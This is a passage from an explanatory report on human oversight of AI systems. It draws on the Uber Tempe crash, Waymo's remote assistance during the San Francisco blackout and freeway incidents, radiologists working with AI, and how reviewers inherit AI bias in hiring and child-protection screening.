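| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; too late to steer around her, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; alert sounds and the car starts to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after classifying them as a pedestrian and tracking them continuously.

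Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. A calculation from those limits shows that a car going just under 45 mph needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers at that speed in a little over two seconds. If the software had predicted her path correctly even 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a full second because Uber was worried about violent braking in response to false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. It alerted the operator only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still doing about 40 mph.

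The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

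The NTSB also found that Uber's poor management of risk had contributed to the crash. People's attention often lapses when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had done little to prevent such lapses. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the video from inside its cars. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

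Uber relied on the operator to guard against the software's brittleness, but its design did not alert her when the software was having difficulty. The object's classification had been changing for four seconds before the software declared an emergency. A deferral rule could have treated these changes as a sign of low confidence and triggered an alert, which might have made her look up. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and let the software brake up to its limits even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

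### Cars that request help

At companies that run driverless cars, the vehicle sends a request when it needs help, and nobody monitors the road continuously. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can advise a truck but not drive it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

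Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar system for its robotaxis. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. A staff member may confirm what the cameras show or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it remains responsible for avoiding collisions because an answer takes seconds. The car resolves the great majority of requests itself before anyone replies.

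This means a small staff is enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, too few to watch them all.

Waiting for requests also spares staff the long, uneventful monitoring that went wrong in Tempe. But they see only the situations the software flags, and they can make mistakes of their own. All the companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that.

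### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could evidently handle a dark intersection. The requests for confirmation caused the trouble. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

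According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

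SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

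Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the software's requests overloaded the staff.

Remote help that is ample on an ordinary day can still run out. Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 remote staff, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Each car drives for an hour between requests for help, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The fleet sends about 13 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40, so they are idle two-thirds of the time and cars hardly ever wait.

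Now suppose the power fails, and each car drives for only 10 minutes between requests. If no car had to queue, the fleet would send 76 requests a minute, almost twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that requests fall to the 40 a minute the staff can handle. At that point 400 cars are driving and 400 are waiting. A request takes 10 minutes instead of half a minute, so the delay is 20 times as long even though cars need help only six times as often.

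The low staffing works on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times. A delivery van that blocks one car doesn't affect a car across town, so 40 requests in the same minute would be very unlikely. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and because they run the same software, they all tend to send the same request.

The real situation can be worse than this calculation, because stalled cars get in each other's way. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

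Doubling the staff to 40 would just about clear the queue in the example, but on an ordinary day the staff would be idle five-sixths of the time. Reducing the requests is cheaper. If each car needed help only every 30 minutes during the blackout, the original 20 people could cope. Waymo chose this approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

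This is reasonable for dark signals, given how many the cars had already crossed. But it relies more on the software in unusual conditions, which is safe only if engineers know the software can handle them. Aurora's requirement that a truck be able to reach safety without an answer is a better general protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the cause of the surge. That requirement is harder to meet in a gridlocked city, where a car may have nowhere to pull over.

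### The freeway closures

During the blackout, Waymo's cars asked for help too often, but on freeways some drove into places they should have recognised as closed.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software could fail to recognise closed ramps and roadworks. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall papers described more than a dozen such incursions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

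On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV was especially concerned that the incursions had continued after Waymo made corrections in the spring, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

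Waymo told the Associated Press that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in other states but continued testing there with trained people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). For freeway driving, Waymo has gone back to the kind of supervision Uber used in Tempe, and it will need to keep the people behind the wheel attentive.

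These incidents resemble the invented lane closure above. Software that does not recognise a closure will not request help with it, so more remote staff would have made no difference. Cars with the same software are also liable to repeat a mistake, as the three that entered the same closure did, whereas if one human driver misreads the cones, the next may well notice the closure. If the software does not flag the problem, somebody else has to, such as a highway agency that reports closures to the company or an employee who notices that a car has left the open lanes. The company can then stop the other cars before they follow.

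### A good average with rare failures

Waymo's cars nevertheless have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

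These are the company's own calculations, but other analyses also had favorable results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million of the driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Institute found 68% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher than theirs in Austin. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

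The crash figures are compatible with the freeway ban because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and the data end four months before the November incidents. The crash statistics also leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or drives among construction workers without hitting anyone.

Even if failures in roadworks did injure people, the average injury rate would barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through roadworks, and cars cause injuries there at 100 times their usual rate. The overall injury rate would rise by only about 1%. A company could report excellent safety per mile while its cars posed a serious danger to road workers, so it needs to measure performance in roadworks, floods and blackouts separately.

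The averages also make it hard to argue for putting a driver back in every car. On city streets, human drivers have several times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars, and a person who often overrode the software could easily cause more crashes than they prevented. The DMV's narrower restriction leaves the cars on city streets but bars them from the roads where they kept failing, until Waymo can show that they detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

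## Perceptual limits and the shared reading of images

A driverless car may enter a closed lane because it failed to detect the cones, or because it detected them but did not work out that they closed the lane. The first failure is a perceptual limit, meaning that the system does not register its input correctly, and the second is a failure of reasoning. The National Academies committee warned that perceptual failures undermine any reasoning that follows. These failures can happen even when the sensors work, as in the Tempe crash, where the software first mistook the woman for a vehicle.

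The kind of failure affects what the person on the team has to contribute. Someone can often correct an AI's perceptual failure just by looking at the picture, but to correct a failure of reasoning, they have to follow the argument and find the faulty step.

### Telling the two failures apart

One way to tell whether a model misread a picture or reasoned badly is to replace the picture with an accurate description in words. If the model then solves the problem, it had misread the picture. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues tried this in *Lost in Perception* (2026) on five models from 2025, using physics and geometry problems. With a description written by a person, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong from the diagram. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of the ones it had got wrong, so its main difficulty was the physics. The test doesn't fully separate perception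 from reasoning, because the researchers count recognising the physical principle in a diagram as perception, and a description that names the principle gives the model part of the reasoning.

Poor perception can also make a reasoning test misleading. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. This improved the results considerably. They also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misperceived objects.

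Some failures fall between the two kinds. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed models two views of an object on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was right 98% of the time about whether the object had turned, but only 53% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People were right about the size 89% of the time, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. The study also tested three open models, whose internal signals researchers can inspect. A simple statistical formula applied to those signals judged the size of the turn better than the models' own answers did, so the signals contained some information about the rotation that the models failed to use.

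### Where people and machines see differently

In 2024, vision software still had obvious trouble recognizing familiar objects at odd angles. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and AI systems on 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. Each image came with a choice of two names, so guessing would score 50%. Half the people first saw their images for 0.04 seconds and the other half for 0.15 seconds. Later, everyone saw their images again for as long as they liked.

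| Viewer | Upright (% right) | Rotated (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98 | 99 |
| People, 0.15 seconds | 98 | 88 |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90 | 70 |
| Five image-recognition networks (average) | 100 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 98 |

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that a similar network had already got wrong. On the other rotated images, people were still almost perfect and the best of the five networks scored 82%.

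People given little time did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks. People rarely did, because a stretcher's overall shape is different. People given only 0.04 seconds had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, while the networks recognised the jellyfish, probably by its markings.

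The experiment is out of date, but people still use it as evidence about current AI. In March 2026, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) cited it to support the statement that AI systems often have difficulty perceiving the world correctly, although one of the 2024 models had already matched people on the same test.

Newer tests are better evidence, and they still show weaknesses. *RotBench* (2025) reports that leading models could tell when a photograph was upright or upside down but struggled with quarter turns. In *KidVis* (2026), a set of basic visual tasks, GPT-5 scored 67 and people 95. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs fit in three trays. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 66% of them within three attempts. It solved 83%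 of the questions about fine differences but only 27.5% of those that involved counting.

Su and colleagues removed the questions that models found easy, so these scores don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary picture. They do show that a model can be excellent at one visual task and poor at another that people find just as easy. To find out whether people can make up for its AI's perceptual limits, an organisation therefore has to run tests on its own task.

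*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) found that 34 of 45 vision models beat people at naming objects from their silhouettes. It also measured how much each model's errors overlapped with people's, after correcting for chance. Only four of the 34 matched the overlap between two people, and the typical model among the other 30 reached 78% of that level. A person and such a model should therefore make somewhat more varied errors than two people would, but they will still miss many of the same things.

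A team gains from this variety only if it has a good way of combining its readers' judgments. Radiologists have tried showing each reader the AI's prediction, and have also used the AI to decide how many people should read each scan.

### Showing each radiologist the prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had only the X-ray. Both the AI and the radiologists gave a probability for each possible abnormality, such as a cloudy area in the lung.

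Most of the radiologists saw different patients under each condition. A second group assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier readings. A third group assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The last two groups let the researchers see how the AI changed the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient.

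Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate still.

On average, the radiologists gained nothing from the AI, although their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions. They also took about 4% longer with it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%, which shows that they had useful information that the AI lacked.

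The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Extra information, used correctly, should not make decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been misusing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the same X-ray, a mistake called correlation neglect.

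The researchers' best-fitting model describes both mistakes in terms of odds:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (AI factor)^0.26

The AI factor is how many times more likely the AI is to give its prediction for a patient with the condition than for one without it. If the two sources were independent, both exponents should be 1.

Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. These are almost four times the starting odds, so the AI factor is almost 4, and the radiologist treats the prediction as fresh evidence for the disease. The formula gives a final estimate of about 50%. The radiologist's estimate has therefore risen because of a prediction that was lower than their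 own and based on the same shadow.

Underweighting the AI would only have made its benefit smaller. The harm came from the double counting.

Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to calculate who should handle each case, and it was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should handle almost everything if a missed case costs less than $100. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. These results were calculated rather than tested in a trial, and they assume that radiologists don't get better at using the AI. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand, which is little practice compared with months of daily use.

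### Letting the AI decide how many people read a scan

Breast screening usually relies on double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to save much of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, about 53,000 to each.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. Sorting cases this way is called triage. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

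*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Many are tumours that the readers overlooked, though some grow after the scan. Sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom screening cleared.

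| | AI group | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | about 21 | about 20 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings per woman | about 1.1 | 2 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% rise in cancers found and a 44% cut in reading work. The approximate figures come from that cut and the published rates. At about 1.1 readings per woman, only about one scan in eight could have had a second reader.

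AusDoc's headline and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both present the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction, which is too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI would be no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, but the researchers report this only as a descriptive result.

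The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance. But screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen by about as much as detections rose, so most of them would probably have stayed unnoticed for more than two years. Some of the women with these cancers will benefit from early treatment, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds should help to show how many women are in each group.

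### Why dividing the cases can work

A radiologist who sees a prediction has to decide how much it adds to what they already know, and the readers of chest X-rays got this wrong. With triage, the software's score determines how many people look at the scan, and each of them can judge it without weighing a probability.

Triage is also easier for the software than deciding correctly who has cancer, because it only has to put most of the cancers in the group that gets two readers. A second reader helps most in that group because there are more cancers for the first reader to miss.

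Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that one reader finds 70% of cancers while two find 80%. Double reading takes 20,000 readings and finds 64 cancers. Now suppose that software gives its top score to 1,000 women, including 60 of the 80 with cancer, and that two readers check those women's scans while one reader checks each of the rest. The pairs find 48 of the 60 cancers, and the single readers find 14 of the other 20. This triage takes 11,000 readings, 45% fewer than double reading, and finds 62 cancers, two fewer.

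This accounts for the lighter workload in Sweden but not for the extra cancers, because taking away second readers can't by itself increase the number of cancers found. The radiologists must have read better than usual, most likely because the software highlighted suspicious spots or because they looked harder at scans they knew to be high-risk. If this help raised the detection rate to 85% for one reader and 90% for two, the total in the example would be 71.

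The Swedish trial combined triage with advice, and the advice seems to have worked. That contradicts any general claim that showing AI output to radiologists fails. Several differences between the two studies could explain why the AI output helped in one and not the other.

The form of the advice may matter most. People overlook things in a large image, and a highlighted spot makes up for this by showing the radiologist where to look. They can then examine the spot and judge for themselves, whereas a probability of 30% gives them nothing to examine.

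The two studies also measured success differently. The Swedish researchers counted diagnosed cancers. The chest X-ray experiment compared radiologists' answers with the opinion of specialists who looked at the same images, so if the AI picked up something real that most of the specialists missed, a radiologist who followed it would have been marked wrong. The chest X-ray software was an academic system from 2019, whereas the Swedish programme used a commercial product, and its radiologists had many months to learn how the software behaved.

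The MASAI trial also did not test the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, because the software never cleared a woman by itself. Researchers would need to compare triage alone, highlighting alone and both together to separate their effects. When MASAI's final results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

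### The cancers a triage could miss

The obvious danger of triage is that the software gives a low score to a scan with a visible tumour. In Sweden, one person still read such a scan instead of two, and that single reader is good protection against brittle software. Suppose that a new type of scanner makes the software in the example less accurate, so that only 40 of the 80 cancers get the top score. Without any highlighting, the readers still find 60 cancers, compared with 62 before. If nobody read the low-scoring scans, they would find 48 with the software working normally and 32 with the new scanner.

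The protection is weaker if the reader reads less carefully after seeing a low score. An experiment that gave mammogram readers deliberately wrong AI advice suggests that they can be swayed in this way. If single readers found only 50% of the cancers in low-scoring scans, the total found would fall from 62 to 58.

Interval cancers are the best check on all of this because they reveal missed tumours, whatever the reason. The Swedish result is reassuring but still compatible with about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. A low total could also hide one kind of tumour that the software consistently underscores, and every clinic with the same software would be liable to repeat the mistake, as Waymo's cars did at the freeway closures.

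A screening programme can look for such a pattern by checking the scores of earlier scans from women with interval cancers, but this takes up to two years. For an earlier warning, it could send a random 5% of low-scoring scans to a second reader who doesn't know the score. On the assumptions above, a programme that screens a million women a year would need 45,000 extra readings, which would find about ten cancers that the first reader missed. That is enough to notice if the software suddenly became much worse, but too few to detect a small decline.

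## Hidden bias and the human reviewer

A hidden bias is a systematic error that nobody has noticed, such as mammography software repeatedly giving low scores to one kind of tumour. Unlike random errors, which can affect any case, systematic errors recur in the same sort of case or affect the same group of people, who then have a worse chance of a correct decision.

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the AI's output before it takes effect. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the prevailing advice to employers who screen job applications with AI, and cites the EU's AI Act, among other rules, in support. By one 2024 count, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

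### Where hidden bias comes from

One source of hidden bias is biased training data. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) gives the example of doctors who have long misdiagnosed a disease in patients with a certain feature. A program that learns from their diagnoses will repeat the mistake. Developers may not notice, because they often test a program on records from the same source, where the mistake counts as a correct answer.

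Bias can also appear when people use a system outside the conditions of its training. A program trained on data from one hospital's patients may do worse at a hospital whose patients are older or come from other ethnic groups. This bias is a form of brittleness that affects particular groups, and testing the program on the new patients can reveal it.

A third source is a badly chosen target. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the software to predict something easier to record. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child-protection workers in and around Pittsburgh decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The workers need to know whether a child is in danger, but according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within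 two years.

Whether a child is removed from home depends on officials' decisions as well as on the danger to the child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research from Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A tool that predicted Michigan's removals perfectly would therefore overstate the danger to Black children compared with white children. More data on removals would not fix this, because the tool would already be predicting removals correctly.

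### The argument for a reviewer

The belief that a human reviewer removes such bias rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer can see the bias.
2. The reviewer judges independently of the AI.
3. The reviewer is less biased than the AI.
4. The reviewer has the information and the authority to overrule it.

Meeting only some of these conditions is not enough. A fair-minded, well-informed recruiter will still repeat the software's bias if its ranking shapes their opinion of the candidates.

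### What a reviewer can see

Suppose that software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. A recruiter who reviews one rejected woman's application may find the decision doubtful, but the software makes doubtful decisions about men too. The bias is the difference between the two error rates, and the recruiter can't work out either rate from one application.

Keeping count helps only slowly. Among 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, there is about a one-in-six chance that the software will wrongly reject at least as many men as women. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). The number of cases they need in each group is then

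(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The bell curve gives 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps require far more cases. Telling 10% from 11% takes nearly 15,000 cases per group.

A recruiter who saw ten qualified applicants a day, half of them women, would need more than six months to see 1,360. They would also have to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers rarely find out how someone they turned away would have done. Allegheny County's call screeners had the same difficulty. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the screeners did not learn what became of the families, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died.

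An audit can find bias that a reviewer misses because it compares many cases. If auditors know the outcomes, they can compare error rates between groups. Otherwise, they can submit the same application under different names, so that a consistent difference in ranking must come from the name. A recruiter sees each application under only one name and can't make that comparison.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an audit of this kind in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. It covered three open language models and some 3 million combinations of job, race and gender, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. The models date from 2024, so these figures don't describe today's models, but the method still works. Wilson and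 Caliskan point out that few laws require such audits.

Audits also have limits. Auditors can find a difference only between groups they think to compare. If they measure errors against a biased record, such as removals from home, they may approve a biased tool. An audit protects people only if someone then changes the software or stops using it.

A reviewer, by contrast, can correct a mistake today without knowing that it belongs to a pattern. To do that, the reviewer has to form an opinion of the case independently of the AI.

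### Whether people judge independently

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, who chose candidates for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men. Their names and memberships indicated that two were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one racial group, two to one.

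Participants did the first round without AI and the others with simulated recommendations. In one version, the recommendations moderately favoured white candidates, a bias the researchers copied from real language models. Other versions reversed the bias or recommended only one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI's advice | AI favours white candidates (%) | People favour white candidates (%) |
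|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Only white candidates | 100 | 90 |
| No white candidates | 0 | 9 |

Without AI, the participants showed no significant racial preference. The argument for a human reviewer requires someone less biased than the AI, and they were, but this did not help because they followed the AI's advice. Inattention can't fully explain why they followed it, since the researchers discarded every round in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. In some conditions, the advice swayed even participants who rated it as poor.

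The experiment did make the bias easy to pass on. The four candidates were equally good and there were only three places, so nothing in the résumés contradicted the advice, and participants could reasonably let a recommendation break the tie. They also saw too few rounds to notice a pattern, and nobody's job was at stake.

Most participants were not professional recruiters, though hiring experience made no detectable difference. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites evidence that even experienced recruiters who are sceptical of AI may accept its feedback. Close calls are also common in real hiring, and a biased recommendation can determine the outcome without looking wrong.

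Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before seeing any résumés. They seemed to choose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Vicente and Matute studied AI errors that people could see for themselves. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which the two colours were split 40 to 60. People working without the AI misjudged only about 6% of these images.

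In an experiment with 199 people, those advised by the AI misjudged 35% of the 40/60 images, and they erred more often as they went on. After the AI was taken away, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. They also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on evenly mixed images, on which it had never advised them.

In another experiment, 98 people worked with the AI first and then alone. Their error rate on the 40/60 images was 37% with the AI and 33% without it. Another 99 people worked in the opposite order, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the AI, so practising alone first did not protect them. About 81% of the participants in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing an AI's errors evidently doesn't guarantee that people will resist them.

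The disease was imaginary, the participants were not doctors, and the second part of each experiment immediately followed the first, so the results can't show how long an inherited bias lasts or how strongly it would affect a trained radiologist. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated contact with biased AI made people more biased in several other tasks. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings, one of several methods against automation bias, reduce the effect.

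If people can inherit an AI's bias, switching the AI off may not restore an organisation's old standard of judgement. Comparing the AI's decisions with those of current staff also becomes a poor test, because staff may agree with its mistakes. A record of decisions made before the AI was introduced is a better benchmark, and Allegheny County has one.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. Hotline workers take reports about children and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the tool affects only the rest, which are mostly about neglect. The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 from county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and mental-health treatment. Above a certain score, investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can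 approve an exception.

Some time after the launch, the county found that a fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

The workers had often resisted the tool's errors. When it displayed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% otherwise. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the agency offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases that the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

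Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for default investigation, and still sent 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, which made overriding harder but did not prevent it. The study is therefore good evidence that information and the authority to override help reviewers.

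The study is weaker evidence that reviewers can remove bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers against the score the tool should have displayed. If the tool's target is biased, that score is biased too, and looking up the correct records won't expose the problem. Most of the errors were also small. Although the workers corrected individual scores, they apparently did not discover the fault behind the errors. Finding it required comparing the stored inputs with recalculated ones across many cases, as an audit does.

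### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the tool had decided alone, compared with 9 when workers used the tool. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. The table gives the new figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

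| Who decides | Black children investigated (%) | White children investigated (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

The main result held up in the second analysis, but another did not. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict. In the second, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

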